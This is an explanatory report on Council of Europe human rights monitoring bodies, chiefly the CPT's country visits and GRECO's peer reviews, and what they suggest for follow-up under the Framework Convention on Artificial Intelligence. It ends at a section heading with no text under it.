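# Council of Europe human rights monitoring and its lessons for international AI oversight

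## The Council of Europe's monitoring bodies and the AI convention

The Council of Europe is an intergovernmental organisation of 46 member states, based in Strasbourg. Ten governments founded it in 1949 to uphold human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It works mainly through treaties, which governments negotiate together and then each decide whether to ratify. A state that has ratified a treaty is a party to it and must comply with it. A state that has only signed is a signatory and does not yet have to apply the treaty.

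The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union, although people often confuse the two. All 27 EU members also belong to the Council of Europe. EU institutions pass laws that apply directly in member countries, and the European Commission can fine companies that break some of them. The Council of Europe cannot pass laws or fine anyone. Each of its member states has one seat on its governing body, the Committee of Ministers. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, but it can join some of the Council's treaties, including the convention on artificial intelligence.

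### Monitoring bodies and the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights, which is part of the Council of Europe, does issue binding judgments on whether a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950. Nearly all complaints come from individuals, who must first have tried the national courts. If the Court finds a violation, the Committee of Ministers supervises how the government carries out the judgment.

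Judges who work from complaints see only the cases that complainants bring. A prisoner who fears the guards may never write to Strasbourg, and a woman who does not know that software scored her benefits claim has no reason to. Judgments often come years after the harm. The Council of Europe therefore also has monitoring bodies for several of its treaties and standards. These are standing groups that examine how states keep a set of commitments and report on each state in turn, including well-run ones, without waiting for a complaint. Their work usually includes country visits, in which a delegation spends some days in a state seeing places, reading documents and interviewing people. The body then writes a report with recommendations, which are specific measures it asks the state to take.

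The main weakness of monitoring compared with a court judgment is that its recommendations do not bind the state. Its strength is that monitors can inspect a police station before anyone is harmed there, and can compare a country with its neighbours on the same points.

The two kinds of supervision also draw on each other. The Court cites the findings of the European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT) when it judges prison conditions. Stoyanova (2025) points out in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the Court also routinely consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the 1950 convention. It could consult the AI convention in the same way. But the Court has no authority over Canada, Japan or the United States, all of which have signed the AI convention. If they ratify it, monitoring is the only supervision the Council of Europe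 could provide for them.

The main monitoring bodies are these:

| Body | Subject | Who sits on it | Country visits | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPT (European Committee for the Prevention of Torture) | Treatment of people in detention | Independent experts, one for each party | Yes | About every four years, plus extra visits when needed |
| GRECO (Group of States against Corruption) | Corruption | Delegations that member states appoint | Yes, by evaluators from other states | Once in each evaluation round, several years apart |
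| GRETA (Group of Experts on Action against Trafficking in Human Beings) | Human trafficking | Up to 15 independent experts | Yes | Once in each round, about every four to five years |
| GREVIO (Group of Experts on Action against Violence against Women and Domestic Violence) | Violence against women, domestic violence | Up to 15 independent experts | Yes | One baseline evaluation, then rounds on chosen themes |
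| ECRI (European Commission against Racism and Intolerance) | Racism and intolerance | Independent experts, one for each member state | Yes | About every five years |
| Advisory Committee on the Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities | Rights of national minorities | 18 independent experts | Yes | About every five years |
| MONEYVAL | Money laundering, terrorist financing | Delegations that member states appoint | Yes, by evaluators from other states | Once in each evaluation round, several years apart |

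Four of the seven bodies supervise a human rights treaty. The CPT supervises the torture convention of 1987, GRETA the trafficking convention of 2005, GREVIO the Istanbul Convention of 2011, and the Advisory Committee the minorities convention, in force since 1998. The explanatory report on the AI convention (Council of Europe, 2024) lists all four treaties among those that the negotiating states may already have joined. Many governments that ratify the AI convention will therefore already have received visits from these bodies. ECRI is not based on a treaty. The Committee of Ministers created it, and it covers every member state, whatever that state has ratified.

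GRECO measures states against anti-corruption standards, and MONEYVAL uses the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets rules against money laundering. Neither is a human rights treaty body, but both are included here because they resemble AI oversight in ways that the human rights bodies do not. Their subjects are technical, and their member states evaluate one another and adopt the results together. GRECO has members outside Europe, including the United States. MONEYVAL spends much of its effort on whether national authorities properly supervise private firms such as banks, and a monitor of the AI convention would have to ask much the same question about AI companies.

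### What the AI convention covers

The AI convention, whose full title is Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, dates from 17 May 2024, when the Committee of Ministers adopted it. The 46 member states negotiated it with the EU and eleven other states, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers. The convention, which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, commits each party to "adopt or maintain" measures on matters such as transparency, accountability, non-discrimination and privacy (Council of Europe, 2024). Parties must also give people remedies when AI systems violate their rights, and have a framework for assessing and reducing risks.

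A framework convention sets broad principles and leaves governments wide discretion over how to apply them. The Council's expert committee on AI argued for this form in a feasibility study of December 2020. As Stoyanova recounts, the committee's reasons were that detailed duties might be premature, that states would join a looser treaty more readily, and that rigid rules could obstruct innovation. Broad wording makes compliance hard to judge, since whether a transparency rule is "adequate" is more open to argument than whether a prison cell measures six square metres. It does not rule out monitoring, however. The minorities treaty is also a framework convention, and its Advisory Committee has examined the parties to it for more than 25 years.

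Article 3 requires each party to apply the convention in full to AI activities of public authorities and of private actors working on their behalf. This covers both a city council that buys a system to rank housing applicants and the company that runs the system for it.

The duty is looser for all other private actors. A party must "address risks and impacts" from their activities in a way that fits the convention's purpose, and it must state in a declaration how it will do so. It can either apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors or take "other appropriate measures". According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, these measures may be administrative or voluntary and do not necessarily require new legislation. A party may change its declaration at any time. Stoyanova, who compared the published drafts, concludes that the level of protection fell because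 of the decision to regulate private actors only indirectly.

Three declarations exist so far. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors. The EU will do the same through its AI Act, the 2024 regulation on AI systems in the European market. Ukraine has chosen other appropriate measures. A monitoring body would therefore have to judge Norway's and Ukraine's treatment of private actors by different standards. The choice matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they are private actors and most of them are American. The United States has signed the convention without making a declaration, but would have to make one when it ratifies.

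Article 3 also takes three areas wholly or partly out of the convention:

- **National security.** A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out. Those activities must still respect international law. Ordinary police work stays inside the convention, and so does a dual-use system when someone uses it for other purposes.
- **National defence.** Defence matters fall outside the convention altogether. The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's own founding statute.
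- **Research and development.** The convention does not apply to systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once a developer releases a system, its design and development come within scope as well, at least in principle.

Anyone monitoring AI developers would soon encounter a gap in the research exclusion. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before offering it to customers, and neither the treaty nor the explanatory report settles whether internal use counts as making the model available. Article 25 separately requires the parties to exchange relevant information, as appropriate, about risks that arise in research, and the exclusion does not affect that duty.

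### What the convention provides for follow-up

Article 23 creates the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of representatives of all the parties. Its tasks include identifying problems in how the convention works, considering the effects of declarations and making recommendations on how to interpret and apply the text. It can also help settle disputes between parties and hold public hearings. The Secretary General of the Council of Europe convenes it when necessary rather than on a fixed schedule, and must convene it if a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers asks.

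The Conference is closer in membership to GRECO than to the CPT, since it consists of governments, not independent experts. It may propose ways of bringing in expertise but must submit them to the Committee of Ministers, where Canada or Japan would have no vote. These provisions neither mention nor forbid country visits, reports on individual parties or a standing group of experts. The only measure Article 23 allows against a party is to restrict its participation. This applies only to states that have lost their membership of the Council, or their relations with it, over serious breaches of its basic principles, so a party cannot be restricted merely for failing to report.

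The Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months of the convention's entry into force. The Council of Europe's explanatory report defines consensus as the absence of sustained objection, without a formal vote, so one government that keeps objecting can hold up the rules for everyone. The report also states that the rules must effectively ensure follow-up, which is the strongest hint of ambition in the scheme. This statement is an aid to reading the treaty, not an authoritative interpretation of it, but a delegation that wants visits or individual reports could reasonably cite it.

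Article 24 requires each party to report to the Conference within two years of becoming a party, and "periodically" after that. The report must describe what the party has done under Article 3 about public authorities and private actors. The Conference decides the format and the process, so the interval between reports, the questions, and the handling of poor or missing reports all depend on its rules.

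Article 26 also requires each party to have at least one domestic mechanism that oversees compliance independently and impartially, with adequate powers, expertise and resources. Governments may give this role to an existing institution, such as a data protection authority or an equality body. They may also place the mechanism inside a government department, provided that it keeps a sufficient distance from those it oversees. This is a weaker form of independence than that of the CPT, whose members serve as individuals.

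When the convention opened for signature, Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reported complaints from commentators that it lacked enforcement mechanisms. The complaint is accurate, but the more important gap is that the convention so far has no procedure by which outsiders examine a state and publish what they find. The CPT and GRECO have such a procedure, though they cannot enforce their recommendations either.

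### Signatures, ratifications and the unwritten rules

The convention is not yet in force. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories. The EU had ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, but no state had. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

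By late October 2026, the United Kingdom, France, Norway and Moldova had not ratified the convention, and France had not signed it. Some web pages state otherwise. In August 2025, Werner updated *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) to report that all four had ratified and that the convention would enter into force on 1 November 2025.

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, so four more are needed, only one of which can come from outside the Council. No EU country has signed in its own name, but 15 of the 19 Council member states outside the EU have, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. At an intergovernmental meeting in April 2026, Moldova, Canada and Israel reported efforts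 to speed up ratification (Council of Europe, *Draft Meeting Report*, 2026).

The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which begins with the last necessary ratification. If that ratification arrived on 15 January 2027, the convention would take effect on 1 May 2027. The Conference would have until 1 May 2028 to agree on its rules, and the first reports would be due by 1 May 2029.

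Until the Conference exists, a committee of government representatives, the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), acts as the convention's custodian, which in practice means tracking and promoting signatures and ratifications. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) give CDNET eleven products to deliver by the end of 2027. Seven of them concern HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing what an AI system may do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A draft of the Conference's rules is not among the eleven, nor was the subject on the agenda of CDNET's first meeting in April 2026. A year is a short time to write rules to which no party may object.

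## Country visits by independent experts

Of the seven bodies in the table above, the CPT has the strongest right to enter a country and inspect. Since 1990 it has sent small teams of doctors, lawyers and prison specialists into prisons, police stations, psychiatric hospitals and immigration centres, often without warning staff. Drafters of rules for the AI convention can learn from it how outsiders establish facts inside a state and what governments asked for in return for access.

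### The duty to admit the CPT

The CPT's *European Convention for the Prevention of Torture* (2002) prints the 1987 treaty that gives the CPT its powers, together with the explanatory report that accompanied it. Under Article 2, each party must permit visits to any place within its jurisdiction where a public authority deprives people of their liberty. Once the CPT has notified the government, it may go to any such place at any time, and under Article 8 the government must give it:

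- access to the country and freedom to travel in it;
- full information on the places where people are in detention;
- unlimited access to those places, including freedom to move around inside them;
- any other information the CPT needs, with due regard to national law and professional ethics.

The CPT may also interview detainees in private and contact anyone who might have relevant information. A government cannot use visa rules to keep a member out, and no state may attach reservations to the treaty. Article 2 applies according to who ordered the detention, regardless of who owns the building, and in March 2025 a delegation inspected four privately run care homes in Austria. This is a useful precedent for visits to AI companies, although the convention binds only the state, which must get the owner to grant access.

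Article 9 of the 1987 treaty lists the only grounds on which a government may object to a visit: national defence, public safety, serious disorder in a place of detention, a person's medical condition, or an urgent interrogation about a serious crime. An objection only delays the visit. The government must start talks with the CPT at once, may have to move the detainee somewhere the CPT can see him, and must supply information about him until the visit takes place. Kriebaum (2002) noted in *CPT Modus Operandi*, a guide for outsiders, that no government had ever invoked the article. Unlike the AI convention, the treaty has no exemption for national security, so a government can cite defence to delay a visit to a military jail but not to cancel it.

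A state can end the visits only by leaving the convention, which requires twelve months' notice. Russia gave notice on 30 October 2025, and its withdrawal took effect on 1 November 2026.

### Choosing a country and giving notice

The CPT makes periodic visits to every party, and ad hoc visits when it considers them necessary, for instance after worrying reports or to check on earlier recommendations. Under the CPT's *Rules of Procedure* (2026), the members choose the countries for the next year's periodic visits before the end of each calendar year and publish their names. If an ad hoc visit cannot wait for the next meeting, the president and two vice-presidents can decide on it.

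The CPT drew lots for the first round of periodic visits. From the second round on, it chose countries by need, based on the time since the last visit, what it had found then and the general human rights situation. Since 1996 it has aimed for an average of four years between periodic visits, but according to its *35th General Report* (2026), it made eight in 2025, and at that rate a full round of 46 states would take almost six years. It also made 14 ad hoc visits in 2025, but these fill the gaps very unevenly. Under the convention, Türkiye has had 28 ad hoc visits and Finland none.

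The CPT receives information from detainees, lawyers, non-governmental organisations, journalists and other international bodies, and its secretariat keeps a file on each country. It does not treat a prisoner's letter as a complaint and never tells the writer whether the letter led to anything. The CPT can act quickly. Birtles (2000), in *The Standards Developed by the European Committee for the Prevention of Torture*, described a visit to Spain in January 1997 that began three days after the CPT learned of the incident that prompted it.

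The convention requires notice but sets no minimum period. For periodic visits the CPT gives it in three stages, as Kriebaum described them:

1. When the CPT has fixed its annual programme, it tells the governments concerned that a visit will take place that year.
2. About two weeks before the visit, it gives the starting date, the probable length and the names of the delegation.
3. A few days before arrival, it sends a list of places it intends to see.

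The list is provisional, and delegations usually add places to it without warning. Advance notice does little harm at prisons, which cannot change their regime or rebuild their cells in a few days. Unannounced visits are usually to police stations, airport transit zones and other small sites, which can clean up in an afternoon. The CPT gives only short notice of ad hoc visits, and in exceptional cases a visit can begin as soon as the government receives the notice.

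GRETA (trafficking) and GREVIO (violence against women) have weaker powers. Their treaties have them organise country visits "in co-operation with the national authorities", and both start from a questionnaire that the government answers. The government therefore knows the programme in advance. That suits a subject such as shelter funding, where most of the evidence is laws, budgets and interviews with officials, but it would be a poor way to find out what happens in police cells.

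### Who sits on the CPT and who travels

Members of parliament choose the candidates for the CPT: each country's delegation to the Parliamentary Assembly, the Council of Europe's assembly of national parliamentarians, puts forward three names, at least two of them its own nationals. The Committee of Ministers then elects one by an absolute majority. A term lasts four years and a member can serve three. Governments therefore have the last word on who joins, and the safeguards apply mostly afterwards:

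- Members must be independent, impartial and available, and they declare conflicts of interest to the CPT's executive secretary.
- The member elected for a state may not join a delegation to that state or take part in adopting the report on it.
- On mission, members cannot be subject to arrest, and their papers are inviolable. They keep lifelong immunity from legal process for what they said and wrote in the job, and only the CPT itself can waive it.
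- The CPT can admonish a member who breaks these duties or suspend him from visits. Referring the case to the Committee of Ministers takes a two-thirds majority.

At the end of 2025 the CPT had 42 members, 24 of them women. Five seats were vacant, those for Bosnia and Herzegovina, Bulgaria, Georgia, Hungary and Russia. Slow nominations are an old problem. Arnaut (2019), in *Improving follow-up to CPT recommendations*, a report for the Parliamentary Assembly, proposed that national parliaments press their governments to nominate candidates on time. A vacancy leaves the CPT with one fewer member and less knowledge of the country, but it does not prevent visits there, since members cannot take part in visits to their own state. Delegations went to Georgia and Hungary in 2025.

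The convention's drafters suggested members with experience of prison administration and medicine, rather than a committee of lawyers. Birtles reported that in 2000 the CPT was short of forensic doctors and people who knew police work. It fills such gaps with outside experts, who work under the authority of the head of delegation. In exceptional cases, a government may refuse to admit a particular expert or interpreter, for example one who has shown bias against it, but it cannot refuse a committee member.

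At least two members normally take part in a visit. When Kriebaum wrote, a delegation to a large country had five or six members, plus one or two experts, two secretariat staff and interpreters, while a delegation to a small country had two to four members.

### Inside a place of detention

A country visit usually begins with private meetings with local organisations, lawyers and academics. The next day the delegation meets ministers and senior officials, then visits the first sites, often in several groups. It can telephone a government liaison officer at any hour for help, for example if a guard who has never heard of the CPT refuses to open a door.

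On arrival the delegation asks the officer in charge how many cells there are, how many people they are meant to hold, how many they hold now and whether anyone is being interrogated elsewhere. Some members then inspect the cells while others read the custody register and other files. Visiting a prison with 400 or more inmates takes a day and a half to two days. A police station takes far less time, and delegations sometimes go at night.

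The delegation asks for a list of everyone in the building and approaches people for interviews out of the guards' hearing, preferably out of their sight. It needs no permission from a judge or prosecutor. A detainee may decline, but the delegation must be able to satisfy itself that this is his own decision. If staff describe someone as too drunk to talk, it checks for itself. It takes advice on security but makes the final decision on measures such as handcuffs during the interview. It may interrupt an interrogation if it suspects ill-treatment, or if it suspects that the police are using the interrogation to keep the delegation from seeing someone.

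CPT delegations look for evidence beyond what detainees allege. Wolff, in a book chapter on the CPT's visits, wrote that every delegation includes at least one physician, who examines visible injuries and reads medical files, and that medical findings are frequently the only proof of injuries. Delegations also watch video recordings, question the prosecutor in charge of a case, and check disciplinary records and registers of the use of force. Prisons are a good place to learn about the police, because inmates can describe the station they came from once its officers no longer have control over them, and the prison doctor may have recorded their injuries on admission. A delegation that examined police conduct in Portugal in November 2024 found that a 2023 agreement between agencies had improved the detection of possible ill-treatment on admission to prison, but that injuries were still not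 documented well enough.

Country visits produce their firmest findings on conditions that a visitor can measure or count. The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT) recommends at least four square metres of living space per prisoner in a shared cell. In one prison in 2025, its delegation found four people living in cells of six square metres, two on a bunk bed and two on mattresses half under it. A single beating with no witnesses and no medical record is much harder to establish, and the CPT cannot put anyone on oath or hold a formal hearing. When facts remain unclear, it can suggest that the state investigate and ask to be told the result. It leaves rulings on violations to the European Court of Human Rights.

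A visit also covers only a sample. In November 2025, the delegation to Germany visited 14 police establishments and five prisons, from which the CPT has to draw conclusions about the police forces and prison systems of 16 states. To do so, it chooses a cross-section and examines each place thoroughly.

CPT delegations used to work only with notebooks. Kriebaum wrote in 2002 that they had decided against tape recorders and photographs. The CPT's rules now list photographs among the material it must keep confidential, and in 2025 one of its working groups drafted a protocol on taking them.

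### From the closing talks to publication

At the end of the visit, the delegation meets the authorities again, usually including ministers, and presents its preliminary findings. It can also make an immediate observation, which is a request for urgent action on a specific point. The CPT confirms these observations in writing and has usually asked for an answer within three months, long before its report is ready.

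The delegation then drafts the report, and the full committee adopts it at one of its three yearly meetings. The government has no vote, but it may submit observations, which the CPT must take into account. In 2025 the committee adopted 25 reports. In urgent cases members can adopt a report by correspondence, after a preliminary vote in which silence counts as agreement.

The CPT's visit report contains recommendations, comments and requests for information. When Birtles was writing, the CPT asked a government for an interim reply within six months of a periodic visit report and a fuller one within twelve. After an ad hoc visit it usually asked for a single reply.

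The CPT's ad hoc visit to Cyprus in 2025 shows the steps from a visit to a published report. From 1 to 4 April, a delegation visited three police establishments in and around Nicosia, the Nicosia Central Prisons, the holding rooms at Larnaca airport and the Pournara reception centre for asylum seekers. On 17 June, the CPT's president, Alan Mitchell, led a delegation to talks with the justice minister, Marios Hartsiotis, and representatives of the police and prison services. They discussed overcrowding, violence between prisoners, health care and long stays in police cells. The committee met in June–July and in November, and it probably adopted the report at the earlier meeting, since a government response was ready by the end of the year. The report was published on 10 December, about eight months after the April visit.

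The CPT heard fewer allegations from prisoners of physical ill-treatment by staff than on earlier visits, and found that hygiene at Pournara had improved. But in the Nicosia prison, up to four people shared cells of less than six square metres. Too few staff worked at night to unlock the toilets, so some prisoners had to urinate in bottles or defecate in bags, which the CPT called degrading.

Eight months was neither fast nor slow. These are seven of the 19 reports that came out in 2025:

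| Visit | Delegation left | Report published | Months between | Automatic publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark (Greenland) | 16 January 2025 | 14 May 2025 | 4 | Yes |
| Moldova | 12 June 2025 | 4 December 2025 | 6 | Yes |
| Cyprus | 4 April 2025 | 10 December 2025 | 8 | No |
| Czechia | 26 April 2024 | 21 March 2025 | 11 | Yes |
| Ireland | 31 May 2024 | 24 July 2025 | 14 | No |
| France (Guadeloupe and French Guiana) | 14 December 2023 | 12 March 2025 | 15 | No |
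| Malta | 5 October 2023 | 10 July 2025 | 21 | No |

States marked "yes" in the last column have agreed in advance that the CPT may publish every future report on them. The longest waits are all in states that decide case by case. Automatically published reports can still take a long time to appear, because the CPT has to write and adopt them first.

### Access in return for confidentiality

Under Article 11, everything the CPT gathers in connection with a visit is confidential, as are its report and its talks with the government. The CPT must publish a report if the state asks it to, and may not publish it otherwise. The only exception is that the CPT may make a public statement about a state that refuses to co-operate or improve. Members, experts and interpreters must keep what they learn confidential even after they leave.

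The model for the CPT was the International Committee of the Red Cross, which visits prisoners of war and reports privately to the authorities that hold them. Birtles explained that these inspections intrude on sensitive matters such as crime, punishment and immigration, and that a state will open its cells and files more readily if the inspectors do not then denounce it. The convention's drafters likewise meant the CPT to help states improve rather than condemn them. To stop governments from abusing this confidentiality, the rules let the CPT publish a whole report if the state publishes only part of it or issues its own summary.

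In its first year the CPT refused all contact with journalists, so newspapers pieced together their own versions of its findings, some of them wrong. Since then it has issued a press release after each visit that names the places visited and the delegation but usually gives no findings.

Some non-governmental organisations and scholars have objected that organisations give the CPT information about prisons but may never learn what its delegations found there. Some have also argued that the ban on publishing personal data without the person's consent could hide ill-treatment. A more basic objection is that confidentiality most benefits the states with the most to hide. Russia is the clearest case. The CPT made 30 visits there between 1998 and 2021 and sent 27 reports, of which Russia released four. Now that Russia has left, the other 23 reports are likely to stay secret, and no independent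 external body inspects its prisons.

Defenders of the arrangement can point out that other states have allowed most of their CPT reports to be published. By August 2000, governments had authorised the publication of 65 of the CPT's 98 reports. By the end of 2025, the CPT's table of reports listed about 520 sent to the current 46 member states, and all but 23 were public. More states have also accepted automatic publication. The CPT (2020) counted 12 by the end of 2019. There were 18 by the end of 2025, and the United Kingdom and Latvia joined early in 2026.

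Keeping reports confidential unless the state agrees to publish them has worked well in most of Europe. Confidentiality helped the CPT gain access, and most governments then found that publication did them little harm. The arrangement works less well in the hard cases. Seven of the 23 unpublished reports concern Türkiye, which has not accepted automatic publication, and in 2019 Arnaut's draft resolution called on it to release the report on a 2016 visit. France, Germany, Italy and Spain have not accepted automatic publication either. They have published nearly all their reports so far, but a future government could stop.

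### How visits go wrong

The simplest way for authorities to defeat a visit is to transfer the detainees shortly before the delegation arrives. Kriebaum described normally busy places of detention that authorities had emptied this way. Delegations can usually detect this from the custody register, which records transfers and shows how full the building was the week before. The CPT regards such transfers, and hiding a particular person, as breaches of the duty to co-operate.

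Checking a delegation's identity at the entrance takes some minutes, but the CPT has treated waits of an hour or more as violations of Article 8. Delegations have also met delays in getting access to detainees' files, medical records and staff lockers. The CPT attributed most of these delays to staff who did not know what it was or what it could ask for, and a call to the liaison officer nearly always solved the problem. A government may attach conditions to sensitive files, for example that only a doctor on the delegation reads medical records, but it may not cite professional secrecy to refuse access altogether.

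Frightened or coached interviewees are harder to detect, because a prisoner who says that all is well gives the same answer whether or not he means it. The delegation can only check his account against his injuries, the records and what others say, including people who have since moved elsewhere. Prisoners may fear other inmates as well as guards. In Moldova in 2025, prisoners described intimidation and threats from dominant groups of inmates in prisons where the authorities had in effect lost control.

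The treaty is weakest in protecting people from reprisals. Visitors have immunity from arrest, and their papers are inviolable, but no article mentions retaliation against the people who talk to them. Those people must rely on the state's general duty to co-operate and on confidentiality, which in this case protects the detainee. The report need not include records of interviews, and the CPT may not publish anything that identifies a person without his consent. By 2000 only one detainee had given that consent, the man whose treatment was the subject of the CPT's 1997 visit to Spain. A more open body would need another way to protect its witnesses.

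Some visits fail after the experts have left, because governments dismiss the findings or receive them too late. The CPT complained in its latest general report that a number of governments answer findings of police ill-treatment by citing the law that forbids it, as if that proved the abuse could not have happened. The CPT first meant to adopt its reports within six months of a visit, but the delay grew to as much as nine months as countries from central and eastern Europe joined. A prison may have a new director by then, which is one reason the closing talks and immediate observations matter so much.

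### What the visits cost

In 2025 the CPT made 22 visits to 20 countries, more than in any earlier year. Its delegations spent 208 days in the field and visited about 180 places, including 74 prisons, 69 police establishments and 11 immigration facilities. A secretariat of 28 people supported them. Only ten of these advised on the substance of the work, and several of the others had temporary contracts. The general report does not include a total budget.

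Four of the 22 visits depended on extra money. Some of it was a voluntary contribution from Germany, and the rest came from exceptional funds that the Committee of Ministers set aside in 2020 during the Covid-19 pandemic. Those funds paid for eight visits between 2022 and 2025 and have now run out. Without the four visits, the CPT would have made 18, one more than in 2001, when it covered 41 states rather than 46. Its president had asked for a larger operating budget in the report on 2019, when the CPT made 16 visits.

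## Peer review between states

In a peer review, officials from several states, rather than independent experts like those the CPT sends, visit another state and draft a report on it. Representatives of all the member states then debate and adopt the report. GRECO, the Group of States against Corruption, has worked this way for about 25 years, and the AI convention's Conference of the Parties could do the same, since it will also consist of governments.

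### Who belongs to GRECO

The Council of Europe's *Resolution (99) 5 establishing the Group of States against Corruption* (1999) reserves full membership of the group, known as GRECO, for states that take part in mutual evaluation without restrictions and accept evaluation themselves. Under GRECO's *Rules of Procedure* (2024), a state can join by notifying the Secretary General, but it also becomes a member automatically when it ratifies either the Council's criminal law convention or its civil law convention on corruption. Ratifying either treaty therefore subjects a state to monitoring, while ratifying the AI convention so far brings only a duty to report.

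GRECO had 48 members in 2025: the 46 Council of Europe states, Kazakhstan and the United States (Politis, *GRECO's 2025 Report Cites Cyprus Reforms as Examples of Good Practice*). Kazakhstan ratified an agreement on the immunities of GRECO's representatives and evaluation teams before it joined in January 2020 (Csúri 2020, *GRECO*). The EU may join if the Committee of Ministers invites it, but it has not become a member.

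The United States belongs to GRECO on the same footing as the European members, and GRECO's annual report for 2025 covers it alongside them. Successive American governments have let teams of officials from other countries assess how the United States prevents corruption in its own institutions. This precedent is encouraging for the AI convention, but it is limited evidence that Washington would accept similar review of AI, because the conduct of its leading AI companies is a more sensitive subject than corruption among officials.

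### One theme for every member

In each evaluation round, GRECO examines every member on a few provisions it selects from the Council's anti-corruption standards. The fourth round dealt with members of parliament, judges and prosecutors. The fifth, launched on 1 January 2017, covers law enforcement agencies and people with "top executive functions", such as ministers and their advisers. The sixth, on local and regional government, began in 2025 with Estonia and Slovakia. The first four visits on GRECO's programme for that round each covered the capital and a smaller town, such as Tallinn and Tartu.

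A common theme lets GRECO ask every state the same questions, compare the answers and recruit evaluators who know the subject. But each round is slow. Romania's turn in the fifth round came almost six years after the launch, so GRECO evaluated the first and last states years apart. In a field that moves as fast as AI, a theme could be out of date before evaluators had visited half the members.

GRECO has an ad hoc procedure for urgent cases. If a member's own head of delegation or a Council of Europe body reliably reports that a reform in that country may seriously violate a standard, GRECO can ask the government for information, appoint rapporteurs and adopt a special report. It needs the state's consent to visit. GRECO has used this procedure for Romania.

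GRECO also publishes a calendar of upcoming evaluations and plenary discussions. The UNCAC Coalition's *Paper on good practices of anti corruption monitoring mechanisms* (2026) explains that such calendars show non-governmental organisations where a review stands and how they can contribute to it.

### From the questionnaire to the draft report

An evaluation starts with a questionnaire, which the government must answer in full, with supporting documents, at least three months before the visit. This gives evaluators time to study the laws and prepare questions about how officials apply them.

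Each of GRECO's 48 members nominates up to five experts, for a maximum of 240. The experts may include the member's own delegates to GRECO. GRECO's Bureau, a small steering group of delegates, proposes a team from different countries, and the plenary approves it. The rules also allow scientific experts on a team "where appropriate". They set no conditions on the record of an evaluator's home country, so an official from a state with serious corruption problems can assess another state.

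According to GRECO's *Evaluation Report Romania* (2023), the team that evaluated Romania consisted of a senior public prosecutor from Austria, a department head in Azerbaijan's prosecution service, an appeal court judge from Greece and a department head in Moldova's justice ministry. Two members of GRECO's secretariat supported them. The team visited Romania from 30 October to 4 November 2022.

The host government drafts the programme of a visit, and the team then agrees to it. The visit normally lasts no more than five days. The CPT, by contrast, has the right to arrive at a police station at night, but it also gathers different evidence. In Romania the evaluators met the presidential administration, the justice ministry, the heads of the police and the Gendarmerie (a police force with military status), the anti-corruption prosecutors, the ombudsperson and the state auditors. They also met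 academics, journalists, civil society groups and police trade unions, who could tell them how the rules worked in practice.

They also collected figures. Romania's police imposed 462 disciplinary sanctions on officers in 2020 and 1,496 in 2022. Written reprimands accounted for almost all of the increase, while dismissals went from 13 to 12.

Under the current rules, which GRECO last amended in June 2024, the draft then goes through these stages:

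1. At least a month before the visit, the secretariat writes a description of the country's laws and institutions. Within 14 days after the visit, each evaluator sends in an analysis with proposed recommendations.
2. The secretariat combines these into a first draft, and the evaluators have 14 days to comment.
3. The government receives the revised draft and has at least 21 days to send written comments. The evaluators decide which of these to accept. If they disagree among themselves, GRECO's executive secretary negotiates a compromise.
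4. All delegations receive the new version at least two weeks before the plenary. On the eve of the meeting, the evaluators and the government's representatives may meet to settle minor points of drafting.

The government therefore has two chances to influence the text before the plenary opens, in addition to its answers to the questionnaire. Some of this influence is fact-checking, which any fair procedure needs. But GRECO keeps the drafts confidential, so outsiders cannot compare the evaluators' first draft on Romania with the report GRECO adopted.

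### The 26 recommendations to Romania

The report on Romania criticises gaps in the rules for top officials, although the country had a national anti-corruption strategy and several specialised agencies. Ministers faced no systematic integrity check on appointment and no restrictions on the jobs they could take after leaving office. The government often legislated by emergency ordinance, which left the public little chance to comment, and GRECO called this an issue of serious concern. In the police and the Gendarmerie, direct superiors largely decided who became a manager.

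GRECO made 15 recommendations on central government and 11 on the two police forces. It marked two as priorities: the use of emergency ordinances and merit-based appointment of police managers. Each recommendation refers to the paragraph that gives the reasons for it. They vary a good deal in precision:

| Subject | What GRECO recommended | What it left to Romania |
|---|---|---|
| Donations to the Gendarmerie | Publish all of them on one web page, with the nature and value of each, the donor's identity and how the Gendarmerie used it | Very little |
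| Conflicts of interest in the Gendarmerie | Lay down rules and a procedure for disclosing and managing them | The content of the rules |
| Public consultation on draft laws | Raise the legal minimum period "to an adequate level" | The number of days |
| Jobs after government office | Develop and apply restrictions, and monitor them effectively | The length of the restrictions and the jobs they cover |
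| Women in the two police forces | Take measures to increase their representation at all levels | The measures, the target and the date |

Anyone can check online whether the first of these recommendations has been met, but the last is worded so loosely that a modest recruitment campaign might satisfy it. GRECO leaves governments this latitude partly because its members have different legal systems, and because each government decides which national institution should act. In three recommendations, GRECO asks Romania to carry out a study and then reform the rules in light of the results. This is sensible where the evaluators could see a problem but not its extent, though a government can also use a study to postpone reform.

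Fourteen of GRECO's 26 recommendations to Romania have two or three numbered parts. The one on codes of conduct, for instance, asks the country to adopt or revise the codes and to enforce them. A government can easily finish the first part and leave the second undone, which may help explain why GRECO later graded most of the 26 as only partly implemented.

### What happens in the plenary

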